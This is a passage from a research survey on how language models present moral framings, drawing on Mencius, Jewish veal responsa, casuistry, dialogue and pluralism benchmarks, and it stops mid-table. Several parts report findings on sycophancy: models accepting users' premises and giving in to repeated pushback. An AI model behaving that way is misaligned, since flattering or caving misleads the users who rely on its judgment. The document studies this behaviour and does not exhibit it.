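*ELEPHANT* tested eight models on advice questions and found that they accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of responses. That is a high rate for questions about people's own lives, which often give only one side's account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) later used an expanded form of the test to compare models at successive stages of training. The expanded test included 3,777 statements with built-in assumptions, and a judge model scored the responses to these only on whether they accepted the framing. These statements would suit research on corrective answers.

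But accepting a premise is often right. In an experiment with replies in six styles of delivery, *FIGS* (2026) found that the framing score was high for correct replies too, so it did not separate them from flattery. This is a serious problem for detecting flattery but less of one for studying framing, where the score only has to record whether the reply accepted the premise, not whether it should have.

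A bigger limitation is that the score covers only premises supplied by the user. In the meat example, the listed positions, not the user's question, introduce the assumption that everything depends on the features of animals, so the score would miss it. Each response also gets a single yes or no, so the score can't record that three positions on a list accept a premise and a fourth denies it.

### Similarity between responses and within them

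Other researchers have compared whole responses without asking what makes them alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar responses to open-ended requests are, both across repeated answers from one model and across different models. In its main example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fall into two clusters.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this example. They labelled what each response compared time to, clustered the responses again, and did not find the two-cluster pattern. They also object to using responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because answers to the same prompt will naturally be more alike than answers to different ones. Some of the effect survived their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

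Their objection to the baseline applies to framing too. If all the answers to a question share a framing, the question itself may be the reason, as with OvertonBench's gun question. Before attributing the framing to the models, a researcher would need to know how often people share a framing when they answer the same question.

Lake and colleagues found that training moved variety from a collection of responses into each response, which further complicates these comparisons. Suppose a model answers five times and presents the same two framings, equally, every time. Comparing the five responses would show no variety of framing, but anyone who read just one would get 1 bit of variety. A base model that picked one of the two framings at random each time might vary more between responses, but each reader would see only one framing. So similarity between responses, even across many models, does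 not show that a user is getting a single framing.

Lake and colleagues' evidence does not show that she is getting several either, because they measured vocabulary and verdicts.

### Alternatives on request

An early study suggests that models could offer alternative framings but tended not to do so unprompted. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard to study ontologies, meaning assumptions about what exists and what people can think or talk about. When asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard gave definitions from biology, culture and other fields. Haghighi and colleagues point out that even the philosophical definition started from the idea of a human as a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after they told it to consider non-Western views. All four chatbots offered alternatives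 to their original responses only when explicitly asked.

The definitions of a human, like the positions on meat, differ but share a starting point. But these chatbots are now several generations old, and the researchers asked each question only once and interpreted the answers themselves. The study is best treated as a historical record, and newer models may well behave differently.

More recent models do change their answers when told which moral outlook to use. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever usually saves some people but harms others. Each model answered every version once under each of nine moral outlooks and once with none, for 3,780 responses in total. The models had to answer yes or no and explain their choice. The table gives six of the ten conditions.

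| Outlook in the instructions | Lever pulled (%) | Explanation conflicts with answer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utilitarianism | 82 | 5 |
| Virtue ethics | 80 | 5 |
| None | 66 | 8 |
| Deontology | 63 | 14 |
| Obeying the law | 37 | 7 |
| Family loyalty | 31 | 9 |

The differences on some individual dilemmas were even larger. Models chose to save a best friend over five strangers 81 percent of the time when told to follow family loyalty, and 13 percent when told to follow fairness. This is strong evidence that models can decide in more than one way. It also fits with Kasat and colleagues' result, since a model told to be "a moral philosopher" still has to choose which philosophy to apply.

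But Ding and colleagues measured verdicts and consistency, which are both imperfect guides to framing. The rate for deontology is almost the same as with no outlook, which could mean that the models gave new reasons for the same choices or that the instruction made little difference. Deontology also had the highest rate of explanations that conflicted with the answer, so in some cases the models may have adopted its vocabulary without changing how they decided. The prompt also asked for answers "without evasion", which discouraged the models from rejecting the choice under any outlook.

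### Testing a list for a shared framing

The evidence for a shared framing is therefore mostly indirect. The table sorts the studies by what they measured.

| Study | What it measured | How close this is to framing |
|---|---|---|
| *ELEPHANT* | Whether a response accepts the user's premises | Measures framing, but only the user's |
| Haghighi and colleagues | Assumptions behind chatbots' answers | Measures framing by interpretation, in a few answers |
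| Namuduri and colleagues | Questions that two texts both answer | Close, but the texts were not moral answers |
| Mulder and colleagues | Topics in lists chosen for varied frames | Near it, because the final score omits the frames |
| Farid and colleagues; Samway and colleagues | Moral theories in explanations | Near it, because different theories can answer one question |
| Kasat and colleagues | Kohlberg stage | Near it, on a scale that assumes a framing |
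| *Artificial Hivemind* | Overall similarity of responses | Further away |
| Ding and colleagues | Verdicts under different moral outlooks | Measures a possible effect of framing |

None of these studies tests whether the conflicting moral positions in a list all answer the same underlying question. Mulder and colleagues come closest, because they assembled lists from articles with different frames, but they graded the lists by topic.

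Researchers could run such a test fairly simply by asking several models for lists of positions on a set of moral questions, then having people label each position with its verdict and the question its reason answers. The labellers should include some who would reject the most common of these underlying questions, because people who take an assumption for granted may not notice it. The researchers could then use $H(F)$ and $H(V \mid F)$ to measure how much of each list's variety came from framings. They would also need lists of the same length drawn from people's written answers to the same moral questions. If the models' lists had a framing entropy of 0.2 bits and the human lists 0.3, the shared framing would probably come mostly from the moral questions themselves. If the human lists instead had 1.2 bits, the models would be leaving out framings that people use.

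## Answering in a tradition's own idiom

If models leave out framings that people use, one remedy is to have them reason as people in a moral tradition do. Most answers describe a tradition from the outside, as in "Confucians generally permit eating meat." An answer in the tradition's own idiom uses the tradition's concepts, its authoritative texts and figures, and its usual forms of argument, such as stories, precedents or commentary. The hope is that reasoning this way will also change how the question is framed.

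### What translation can lose

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave one reason to think that a neutral report isn't enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) examines the role that traditions play in judgments about truth and falsity. He argued that people always reason about justice by the standards of some tradition, and that translation between traditions can therefore fail. One of his examples is a city in Northern Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, means St Columba's oak grove, while the name Londonderry dates from a seventeenth-century English settlement. Both names refer to the same place, but each presupposes a history that users of the other may reject, so a translator who swaps them changes what the speaker has accepted.

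MacIntyre thought that people discover what a translation leaves out by learning the other tradition's language as a child would, as a "second first language". He distrusted modern international languages, including the kind of English that chatbots now mostly write, because their speakers tend to assume that they can say anything in them.

Jürgen Habermas treated translation as a problem of democratic politics. He agreed with the philosopher John Rawls that officials need nonreligious reasons to justify coercive laws. The Immanent Frame's *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* explains that Habermas limited this requirement to parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations. Elsewhere, citizens may argue in purely religious terms and hope somebody translates their reasons later. A passage quoted in the Religious Studies Project's *Habermas and the Problem with the ‘Problem’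 of Religion in Public Discourse* calls this condition the "translation proviso".

Habermas worried that Rawls's version put an unequal burden on religious citizens, who must find secular reasons for their views while secular citizens can use the reasons they already have. So he asked secular citizens to help translate religious arguments and to stay open to the possibility of truth in religious claims. Critics reply that the burden is still unequal, because only the religious view needs translating before a parliament can use it. Holst and Molander, in *Jürgen Habermas on Public Reason and Religion*, examine Habermas's assumption that religious citizens carry a special burden. That assumption is open to some doubt, since a secular vegan with an unusual theory of animal rights also has to find reasons that other people share.

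Even Habermas's rule gives no reason to translate a chatbot's answer to someone wondering about dinner, because the answer isn't a law. The rule would apply if a ministry used the chatbot to draft the grounds for a ban on veal. If the chatbot translates the dinner answer anyway, a religious user sees her question restated in terms she may not accept, and a secular user never has to deal with an unfamiliar idiom.

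### The ox and the king

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, discusses killing an animal in a conversation with King Xuan of Qi (*Liang Hui Wang I*, Chinese Text Project, in Chinese with an English translation). The king asks whether he is capable of protecting his people. Mencius answers with a story he has heard about the king, who once saw a man leading an ox to slaughter to consecrate a bell with its blood. The king couldn't bear the ox's frightened look and told the man to use a sheep instead.

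The king's subjects thought he was being stingy, since an ox is worth more than a sheep. The king denies it, but Mencius asks why the sheep was any different if the ox's innocence upset him. The king laughs and admits that he doesn't know what he was thinking. Mencius explains, "You saw the ox, and had not seen the sheep." A good person who has seen animals alive can't bear to see them die, and after hearing their cries he can't bear to eat their flesh, so he keeps away from the slaughterhouse and the kitchen.

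Mencius wants the king to recognise his own compassion, not to change what he eats, and to explain why that compassion has reached an ox but not his people. He argues that a man who can lift three thousand catties can surely lift a feather, so the king must be unwilling rather than unable to help them. The ICAR's *ATC — Mencius, presence, ox*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, classes the passage under arguments from presence. The label fits because the king's compassion depended on which animal was in front of him.

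Suppose a user asks a system that reasons this way whether it is wrong to eat meat. It might ask whether she has ever been unable to eat an animal because she had seen it alive. It would treat her reluctance as a good sign, then ask whether she shows the same kindness to the people around her, perhaps the workers who cut up the meat. Other conversations in the same chapter would also be relevant. In one, a sign of good government is that people of seventy can eat meat. In another, a king with fat meat in his kitchen and starving subjects is leading beasts to devour men.

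A one-line summary might say "Confucianism permits eating meat but values compassion for animals." This isn't false, but it leaves out the sheep and the king, whose character is the subject of the conversation. Someone who reasons from animals' features must either treat the ox and the sheep alike or find some difference between them, and Mencius does neither. The summary also presents compassion for animals as the conclusion, while Mencius uses it as evidence that the king could be kind to people.

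Some of the shared framing remains even here. Mencius finds it strange that kindness reaches animals and not people, and his surprise makes sense only if people come first. He was also talking about a sacrifice, so any answer about supermarket meat is an extrapolation that a Confucian scholar might dispute.

### The veal calf in Jewish law

A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law, based on the Bible, the Talmud (the ancient record of rabbinic debate) and later rulings. *Veal Calves* (Barmash, 2007) is a responsum written for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, one of the religion's main branches. It addresses whether the conditions on veal farms mean that Jews may no longer raise, sell, buy or eat veal.

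Barmash begins with biblical commands, such as the duty to help an enemy's donkey struggling under its load. From such verses the rabbis derived a prohibition on inflicting suffering on animals, called *tza'ar ba'alei hayyim*. But many authorities think human need overrides it. In the fifteenth century, Rabbi Israel Isserlein considered whether people may pluck feathers from live geese. He thought the prohibition probably didn't apply, because the feathers were useful, but he noted that Jews refrained from plucking them anyway, perhaps because they didn't want to be cruel.

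Barmash uses this case to establish a second ground, the prohibition of cruelty (*akhzariyut*), which concerns what an act does to the character of the person who does it. A human benefit can outweigh an animal's pain under the first prohibition, but it doesn't cancel the second. Barmash concludes that the conditions on most veal farms violate both, and that Jews may sell, buy and eat veal only if the calves had room to lie down and turn around, a proper diet, clean bedding and limited isolation.

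An earlier responsum, issued in 1982 by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority, relied on further grounds, which Kurtz (2025) summarises in *Unpacking the Iggerot*. Jewish law forbids eating an animal with certain fatal defects. Feinstein learned that only 15 percent of veal calves were free of them by the stricter estimate, and about 45 percent by the more lenient one. He could therefore no longer presume that a calf was fit to eat, and required a closer examination of each one. He also thought that farmers who fed calves chemicals merely to whiten the meat were deceiving the buyer. His remaining objection, that the calves suffered for no adequate reason, was the only one about what people may do to animals.

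"Judaism permits eating meat but forbids causing animals needless suffering" is a fair summary of much of this. It is also almost the same as the good-life position on the original list, so a program that removes repeats might well delete it. The list would then leave out the points about defective lungs, the deceived customer and what cruelty does to people, as well as the form of the argument, in which a ruling about goose feathers helps to decide a case about calves.

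The rulings also depend on particular facts, and a summary that begins "Judaism permits" doesn't show when those facts held. Rabbi J. David Bleich objected that Feinstein seemed to have incomplete information, because formula feeding also lowers the cost of veal and changes its taste. In 2015 Rabbi Moshe Tendler, who had put the question to Feinstein, visited a slaughterhouse, saw healthier animals and suggested that the reasons for the ruling might be disappearing. Barmash asked the committee to check again after January 1, 2018, whether farms had improved.

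The responsum changes the framing less than Mencius does. The question is still whether people may eat something, and an animal's capacity to suffer still matters. But someone could accept the responsum while denying that the animal's features settle the question, which was not possible with any of the original four positions.

### Building a system that can do it

The easiest method is to instruct the model to reason as a Confucian or a rabbi would. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) offers some evidence that instructions help. Its benchmark has 120 scenarios in which people ask for Christian guidance. Some concern core beliefs, some concern disputes between traditions, and in others directing the person to human help matters more than theology. Chao compared 14 models' ordinary behaviour with their behaviour under three sets of guiding instructions, scoring 8,792 responses. The instructions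 raised scores by 3.96 points on average, and every model improved. Chao works at a company called Fide AI. The benchmark rewards appropriate guidance, which is broader than reasoning in a tradition's idiom.

A developer can also use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages related to the question and gives the model both the passages and the question. Suitable collections are appearing, such as *SiPaKosa* (2026), a corpus of canonical and classical Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali.

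Ordinary retrieval looks for passages with a similar meaning, so a search for veal or confinement might never find Isserlein's responsum on geese. It takes a legal scholar to see that a ruling about goose feathers bears on the treatment of calves. The search would need to follow the tradition's own connections, such as later rabbis' citations of earlier ones. The ox passage in Mencius is easier because it is about killing and eating animals and makes sense on its own.

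The most expensive option is to train a model on a community's texts, as Modular Pluralism does with several small models. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of models built around Arabic and tested on Islamic knowledge. But a language and a tradition don't cover the same people, since many Arabic speakers are Christian and most Muslims speak another language at home.

All three methods steer a model towards one perspective, so they are ways to achieve steerable pluralism. Answering in a tradition's own idiom is a higher standard than matching its verdict. A model told to answer from Jewish law could say that eating meat is permitted if nobody made the animal suffer needlessly, and that answer would probably count as faithful in a test of its verdict. To produce an Overton-pluralistic response from steered answers, a developer would also have to choose several traditions and present their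 answers together, preferably without a final model that rewrites them all in one voice.

### Tests of religious answers

Many tests in this area measure knowledge. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on Islamic subjects, including the Quran, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence). *Jais 2* includes a further 1,000 on fiqh, written by the model's developers. These tests are useful as a minimum, because a model that doesn't know the sources can't reason from them. But a model can answer multiple-choice questions without making an argument in any idiom.

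*IslamicMMLU* acknowledges that multiple choice also fits fiqh badly, because different schools of law can give different valid rulings on the same act. A model may lose a point for giving a valid ruling from a different school than the answer key's. The benchmark therefore includes a task that tests whether a model favours one school.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) asked models for rulings from each of the four main Sunni schools, in Arabic and English. It also tested whether they declined to answer when they should. GPT-4o was the most accurate, while Gemini and Fanar were better at declining. Every model did worse in Arabic, the language of the main sources, than in English. These models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed.

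*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) comes closer to testing an idiom. It draws on 38 legal texts from several schools, spanning about 1,200 years, and is designed to test whether a model can identify the rationale behind a ruling (the *'illah*) and apply it by analogy to a new case. Barmash makes a similar move from geese to calves, so a Jewish version of the test could require a model to make that step.

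Another benchmark, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), checks whether advice on everyday ethical questions mentions religion at all. Any mention of a religion, a practice such as prayer, or a leader such as an imam earns full marks, so "some people find it helps to pray" would pass. This scoring suits a study of omission, but a model could pass every time without reasoning in religious terms.

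### Gloo's benchmark and the secular default

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that models have their own default framing, which they call Procedural Secularism. Responses with this framing avoid theological commitments, prioritize individual autonomy and well-being, and rely on the language of therapy or consensus.

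The study tested 20 models, in versions available in December 2025, on 807 questions about seven areas of life. About 57 percent were subjective. Language models acting as expert judges scored the answers from 0 to 100 under two rubrics, one meant to suit many worldviews and one based on a Christian account of a good life.

| Area | Christian rubric | General rubric | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
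| Faith | 48 | 79 | −31 |
| Happiness | 61 | 82 | −21 |
| Meaning | 55 | 74 | −19 |
| Finances | 67 | 83 | −16 |
| Relationships | 73 | 84 | −11 |
| Character | 56 | 66 | −10 |
| Health | 75 | 80 | −5 |

The overall average fell from 78 to 61, and every model lost between 10 and 22 points. Scores in the six areas other than faith fell by an average of about 14 points, so the drop wasn't confined to religious questions.

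One example shows what the judges objected to. A user is struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt her deeply. The typical answer says that forgiving can help her heal, and suggests journaling or a therapist. The answer that scores well under the Christian rubric says that Scripture calls people to forgive as God has forgiven them, and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor. Both encourage forgiveness and neither demands reconciliation. But the typical answer presents forgiving as something she might do for her own sake, while the Christian one presents it as asked of her. In Habermas's terms, the typical answer has translated forgiveness into secular language when no translation was needed.

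The scores are weaker evidence than the example. A rubric that rewards Christian grounding will lower the score of any answer without it, and the user in the example never said she was a Christian. A Buddhist or Stoic rubric might produce a similar fall. The study also has no human baseline. If pastors who received the same question from a stranger scored 65, the models' 61 would seem much less of a shortfall. Skytland and colleagues attribute the gap to training that favours broad acceptability and safety, but they didn't compare models before and after such training.

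The researchers also have an interest in the result. The four lead authors work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other Christian organisations, and the others came from two Christian organisations. Gloo stands to benefit if customers believe that general-purpose models serve Christians badly. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and the researchers are open about using a Christian standard, but an independent group should repeat the test with rubrics from several traditions.

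Skytland and colleagues concede that models can produce confessional content when a user asks for it directly, so the benchmark is mainly evidence about what models do by default. Defaults matter a great deal for an Overton-pluralistic system because a user who doesn't know that a framing exists won't ask for it.

### Caricature and sameness

A model that can imitate a tradition may still do it badly. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang tested for caricature, which they defined as exaggerating a group's characteristics beyond what the topic calls for. They found GPT-4 especially prone to it when simulating political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. GPT-4 is several generations old, and imitating a group's members differs from reasoning in a tradition, but the risk is similar. A caricature of a Confucian answer about meat would probably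 mention harmony several times, although the ox passage never mentions it.

An answer can also fail in the opposite way, by changing only its vocabulary. Farid and colleagues, whose study of moral dilemmas in six languages found mostly utilitarian explanations, also looked at the order of the reasoning. They had a judge model label 15 possible stages in one model's explanations. The pattern was broadly the same in every language, and the most common stages were identifying the problem and applying an ethical framework. Mencius, by contrast, starts from something the king has done, and Barmash starts from commandments and precedents.

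Models also didn't match a community's judgments best when working in its own language. On dilemmas written and judged by Chinese speakers, the 13 models matched the Chinese judgments best when working in Russian. But Farid and colleagues changed only the language and didn't ask the models to follow any tradition, so this is evidence against relying on translation to vary the framing, not against prompting or retrieval. Ding and colleagues found that explicit moral outlooks can greatly change models' verdicts, which suggests that instructions have a larger effect than switching language.

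A developer could check for both failures with cases in which a tradition's reasoning differs from the obvious summary. Someone who knows only that Jewish law forbids needless animal suffering would probably say that it forbids plucking live geese because of the pain. Isserlein reached the same practical advice through different reasoning. A model that gave the pain as the reason would reach the right verdict without using the tradition's own idiom.

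### Who can follow it, and who may say it

Outsiders may not understand an answer written in a tradition's own idiom. They need to know who Isserlein was and why his opinion matters to follow the responsum, though Mencius needs much less explanation. A system can add short glosses and put a plain summary next to the idiomatic answer so that the reader sees what each provides. These aids won't teach the tradition as what MacIntyre calls a second first language, but a reader can notice that it starts from a different question without becoming fluent in it.

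Traditions also disagree internally. Barmash's responsum passed with the support of nine of the 21 members, while five voted against it and seven abstained. Rabbi David Golinkin had also ruled against such veal, but Barmash disagreed with his view that any good reason could justify causing an animal pain. *FaithfulBench* (2026) notes that Buddhist schools share no single canon. It bases its 52 Buddhist scenarios mainly on the Dhammapada, an anthology of 423 verses that the main branches share in some version, and adds texts from particular schools.

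A system should therefore name the text or person whose reasoning it follows, as in "Barmash argued in 2007", instead of stating what Judaism holds. Answering in the tradition's idiom helps here because a responsum sets out its opponents' precedents as part of its argument, whereas a summary must either give one verdict or say that opinions differ.

A harder problem is that a model has no standing in the tradition. A rabbi's ruling carries weight partly because of who the rabbi is and which community accepts it, and a model lacks that position and acceptance even if its imitation is perfect. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), which used models to translate Buddhist texts from Pali and to check the translations, states that this use doesn't transfer textual authority to the models or let them settle doctrine. Skytland and colleagues worry that a user may trust an answer because it matches her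 faith, even though the model is reproducing patterns from its training data and has no community behind it.

The problem is worst when a system issues new rulings. Any well-read outsider could explain how Barmash reasoned about veal, but telling a particular woman that she may serve it on Friday is a rabbi's job, and the system should send her to one. Traditions may also differ on how much it matters who is speaking. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), which considers a "sacred" text generated by a model, takes a cautiously optimistic view of such AI from a Buddhist standpoint.

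Finally, an answer that places several idioms side by side may leave them unconnected. MacIntyre didn't think traditions were sealed off from one another. Bernstein writes in his review, *Whose Justice?*, that MacIntyre's rival traditions "are not self-enclosed window-less monads". MacIntyre thought that a tradition can run into problems it can't solve by its own standards, and that its members may then find a better explanation in a rival tradition.

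The traditions in the meat example overlap in places. The Talmud tells of a calf on its way to slaughter that hid its head under the robe of Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi. The rabbi told it to go, because it was created for slaughter, and heaven punished him with suffering. King Xuan faced nearly the same scene and spared the animal. In both stories the killing is permitted, and the moral question is how a powerful man responds to a frightened animal.

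The two traditions also give conflicting advice. Mencius's good person keeps away from the slaughterhouse to protect his compassion. Barmash tells buyers to find out how the calf lived, and Tendler went to the slaughterhouse to see for himself. A Mencian could say that regular visits would harden the visitor, and Barmash could answer that the calves came to be kept in such narrow stalls because people stayed away. Two summaries saying that each tradition permits meat and values compassion would have hidden this disagreement. But somebody has to point it out, and a system that does so in neutral prose is again translating the traditions out of their own idioms.

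## Changing the structure of the response

Answering in a tradition's idiom changes the form of an answer, since Mencius reasoned in conversation and Barmash in a responsum. A developer can also change the form without adopting a tradition. The system can compare cases, write a dialogue, tell a story or ask the user questions instead of listing positions.

### What a list already assumes

The list of positions on eating meat gives one verdict per line, with one reason for each. That layout suits a reader who is choosing among options by weighing considerations, but it suits other views less well. The mother-in-law Murdoch describes has no choice to make, and Diamond needs several pages of examples to make her point. The list also has no room for replies from one position to another. A position that rejects the question the other four answer still looks like a fifth option.

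The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the best-known argument that form matters in this way. In *Love's Knowledge*, a collection of essays on philosophy and literature, Nussbaum (1990) defends an account of ethical understanding that involves emotion as well as intellect and gives a kind of priority to perceiving particular people and situations. Her argument about form runs roughly as follows:

1. A writer's choice of genre, structure and style expresses a view of what matters in life.
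2. On some views, what matters most is particular, surprising and hard to summarise.
3. Plain, general prose expresses nearly the opposite, so a writer who states such a view in that prose partly undercuts it.

Nussbaum concludes that some moral views need a literary form. Philosophy Now's *Loves Knowledge*, a review of the book, attributes to her the belief that only novels like Henry James's have the subtlety and emotional force that moral life calls for. That seems too strong, since Diamond conveyed her view in an essay, though one with a poem in it, and Nussbaum argues her own case in essays too. A developer needs only the weaker claim that a form can make a view easier or harder to express. The phrase "fellow creature" supports this claim, because on a list it reads as one more feature of animals.

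### Comparing cases

Casuistry is the old practice of settling moral problems by comparing them with clearer ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to revive it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), after working with an American commission on research with human subjects. Gaffney recounts in a 1990 review of the book, also titled *The Abuse of Casuistry*, that the eleven commissioners largely agreed on what to recommend but differed widely over why. Jonsen and Toulmin thought moral arguments get their strength from many parallel considerations, "like strands to a rope" (quoted in Tallmon's *Casuistry*, 2001), whereas the meat list gives only one consideration for each verdict.

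In *Methods in Bioethics*, Arras (2017) illustrates casuistry with a case from a neonatal intensive care unit. A boy born at 28 weeks was still on a ventilator ten months later and weighed 6.6 pounds. His doctors saw no hope, but his parents wanted everything done. A casuist first describes the case in detail, along with the maxims it brings to mind, such as that parents should normally decide for their children and that doctors need not offer futile treatment. She then places it between clear cases. At one end are ordinary, well-meaning parents whose decisions doctors respect. At the other is a baby the same unit had treated years before, whose doctors refused to perform the painful surgery his parents wanted although he was already dying. The staff thought the boy's case was closer to the dying baby's, because in both the treatment was futile and a heavy burden on the child.

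So a system using this structure needs a detailed case and a stock of settled ones, and it produces a judgment about what the case most resembles. For a user who asks about eating meat, it might write:

> Hardly anyone blames a family in the Arctic for hunting seals when there is little else to eat. If a man lets his pigs starve because feeding them is a nuisance, hardly anyone defends him. Buying a supermarket chicken lies somewhere between these cases, because the chicken feeds people but may have suffered in ways its keeper could have prevented. Which case it is closer to depends on how the chicken lived and what else you could have eaten.

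All of these cases concern what people do to animals, so the sketch keeps the framing of the original list. A different line of cases would change that framing. The system could present the meal as a matter of hospitality by comparing refusing a grandmother's stew with refusing to drink a toast at a wedding. It could present raising cattle as a matter of shared resources by comparing it with watering a lawn in a drought.

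Arras describes a real dispute of this kind, over whether surgeons may take organs from anencephalic newborns, who lack most of the brain. Supporters compared these infants with brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Some opponents compared them with nonviable fetuses, whose lives researchers may not shorten. Arras points out that a casuist needs principles of relevance to choose between such comparisons, and that these principles bring in views about death, personhood and respect. He uses the term "moral diagnosis" for working out what a case is really about.

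*Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* tries to answer five objections, including the standard complaint that different starting cases lead to different conclusions. For a system meant to show a range of views, this dependence on starting cases is close to an advantage. Three lines of cases, presented together, would show three framings without much theory. But with only one line, the framing may be harder to notice than in a list, because the reader is busy judging the examples.

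Cases can also show which framing someone holds. Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, notes that unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a standard for judging other cases. Meat grown from cells, with no animal killed, might become such a standard. A person who still refuses to eat it probably has some concern other than what happens to animals.

The method has trouble with questions of scale. Gaffney objects that some moral questions about large social arrangements don't reduce to sets of comparable cases. The worry that cattle use too much land is an example, since no single dinner uses much. Schauer, writing about courts in a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, warns that judges facing a concrete dispute can think its most striking features are more typical than they are. The commissioners could agree on cases because they left their reasons aside,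 and a response that does the same may leave out the framings, which would be a drawback for Overton pluralism.

### Dialogue

To write a dialogue, the system needs speakers with different views, at least one of whom is free to reject what another has assumed. The result is an exchange in which "that's the wrong question" is an ordinary remark. Corrective answers are therefore easier to express than they are in a list. A short dialogue about meat, told as reported speech, might go like this:

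> Ana thinks eating chicken is wrong because chickens feel pain. Ben replies that a good farm and a quick death involve very little pain. Teresa wonders why they are both talking about chickens. Her family gives up meat on Fridays, and when her son asks why, she tells him about their church. Ben calls that a custom, not a reason. Teresa asks him why he still wears his grandfather's watch, which keeps terrible time.

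Without Teresa, the main objection to changing the structure applies in full. Ana and Ben could argue for pages about how much pain there is and how much it matters, and they would still be answering the question behind the original list. Their quarrel might even make the response look more varied than a list would. Dialogue may encourage this, because the easiest thing to disagree about is whatever the other person has just raised. Teresa is in the sketch because its writer already had a second framing in mind, which the dialogue made room for but didn't produce.

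*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python library for running such exchanges. Users create agents, language models that can take on personas, and choose which agents see whose responses. Agents answer separately in an ensemble, build on earlier answers in a chain, and go back and forth in pairs in a debate. In a graph, the user defines the connections between agents. A moderator can then summarise the responses. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this interactional pluralism, because users control the rules of the exchange as well as the mix of views.

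Agents can share one task or have separate ones, so a developer could give Teresa's agent its own question. The library's ready-made instructions make her interruption less likely, because many of them, apart from the debate template, tell agents to build on one another's responses instead of arguing. Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed informally that models kept to their personas better when told to avoid being "overly polite".

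They tested whether such instructions work by running debates on 30 ballot measures. The two conditions differed by one line, which told the agents either to give more weight to rational arguments or to value emotional communication, including testimony and storytelling. Twenty crowdworkers then read pairs of final responses and correctly picked out the rational or the emotional one 89 percent of the time. So a developer can change the manner of a debate with a single sentence. But both versions addressed the same ballot measure, and nobody checked whether the emotional responses framed it as a different issue.

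### Narrative

A story starts from a person and a situation, and it can end with a change in how that person sees things, with or without a verdict. Nussbaum's later essay *Literature and Ethical Theory* follows Maggie Verver, the heroine of James's *The Golden Bowl*, as she does almost nothing except watch her family. Her father blushes and turns away, and her husband wanders from one dark room to another. Maggie's watching would be hard to include in a list, for the same reason the mother-in-law example was.

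Stories therefore suit framings about character and perception. A story about a girl who names a lamb and later finds it on her plate could convey what Diamond means by a fellow creature without stating that lambs have a feature that gives them a moral claim on us.

But a storyteller can persuade readers by choosing the details. If the lamb has a name and the farmer's debts never come up, readers will probably side with the lamb, and they will find it hard to object to an assumption that nobody stated. One story also tends to express one vision, so covering an Overton window would take several, and few people who ask a chatbot about dinner want to read that many. The stories might not differ much either, since Namuduri and colleagues found that models reuse the same structures more than human writers do. A sentence of commentary after each story would help readers see which view it expresses,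 but it would also restore some of the plain prose that Nussbaum distrusts.

### Questions put to the user

A system can also help the user work out her own view by questioning her. Tallmon describes the Socratic method as drawing out a proposition's implications by question and answer, and applying the rule that contradictory statements can't both be true. Jonsen gave doctors a more structured method, in which they must consider medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life and the wider context. Each topic leads to further questions, such as whether the patient understands her situation or whether someone is coercing her.

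Those topics make sense in a hospital, but they fix in advance what a case can be about. The same could happen with questions about meat. If a system responds with "Do you think fish feel pain?" and then "Would a painless death make a difference?", it gives no verdict but keeps the whole framing of the original list.

A more open question leaves room for the user's own framing, which a developer might never have thought of. Tallmon describes a woman whose husband was on a ventilator that he couldn't tolerate without heavy sedation. His doctor asked her to choose between prolonging his life in that state and giving him a few days in which he could talk to his family. She chose the few days because, she said, "he's not really living, he's just existing." The doctor had offered two courses of treatment, and she decided between them using her own distinction between living and existing.

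But a user who only answers questions may never see a framing she didn't already have. If she arrived thinking that everything depends on what chickens feel, she may leave with the same idea, only better organized. (A decision tree would show her alternatives, but they would have to be chosen in advance.) The system therefore has to introduce other framings at some point, and keep presenting them even if she dislikes them.

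Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, found that two models were poor at something similar. They argue that pluralism depends on what happens over a conversation, and that it requires three behaviours:

- Scoping: the model marks a view as partial, for instance as one perspective among several.
- Signalling: it names the conflict between the user's view and other reasonable views or the evidence.
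- Repair: it changes its position because of new evidence, an argument or a neglected value, and not because the user insists.

Their Pluralistic Repair Score averages the following product over the replies a model gives under pressure:

$$S \cdot G \cdot \tilde{R}$$

$S$ is 1 if the reply scopes and 0 if it doesn't, and $G$ is 1 if the reply signals and 0 if it doesn't. $\tilde{R}$ is 1 if the model revises its position on principle or holds it with a justification, 0.5 if its grounds for revising are mixed, and 0 if it gives in. The formula multiplies the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

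Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-turn conversations. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and asks the model to agree, then repeats the demand without any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all 198 and GPT-4o received 100. Outside coders judged the replies.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
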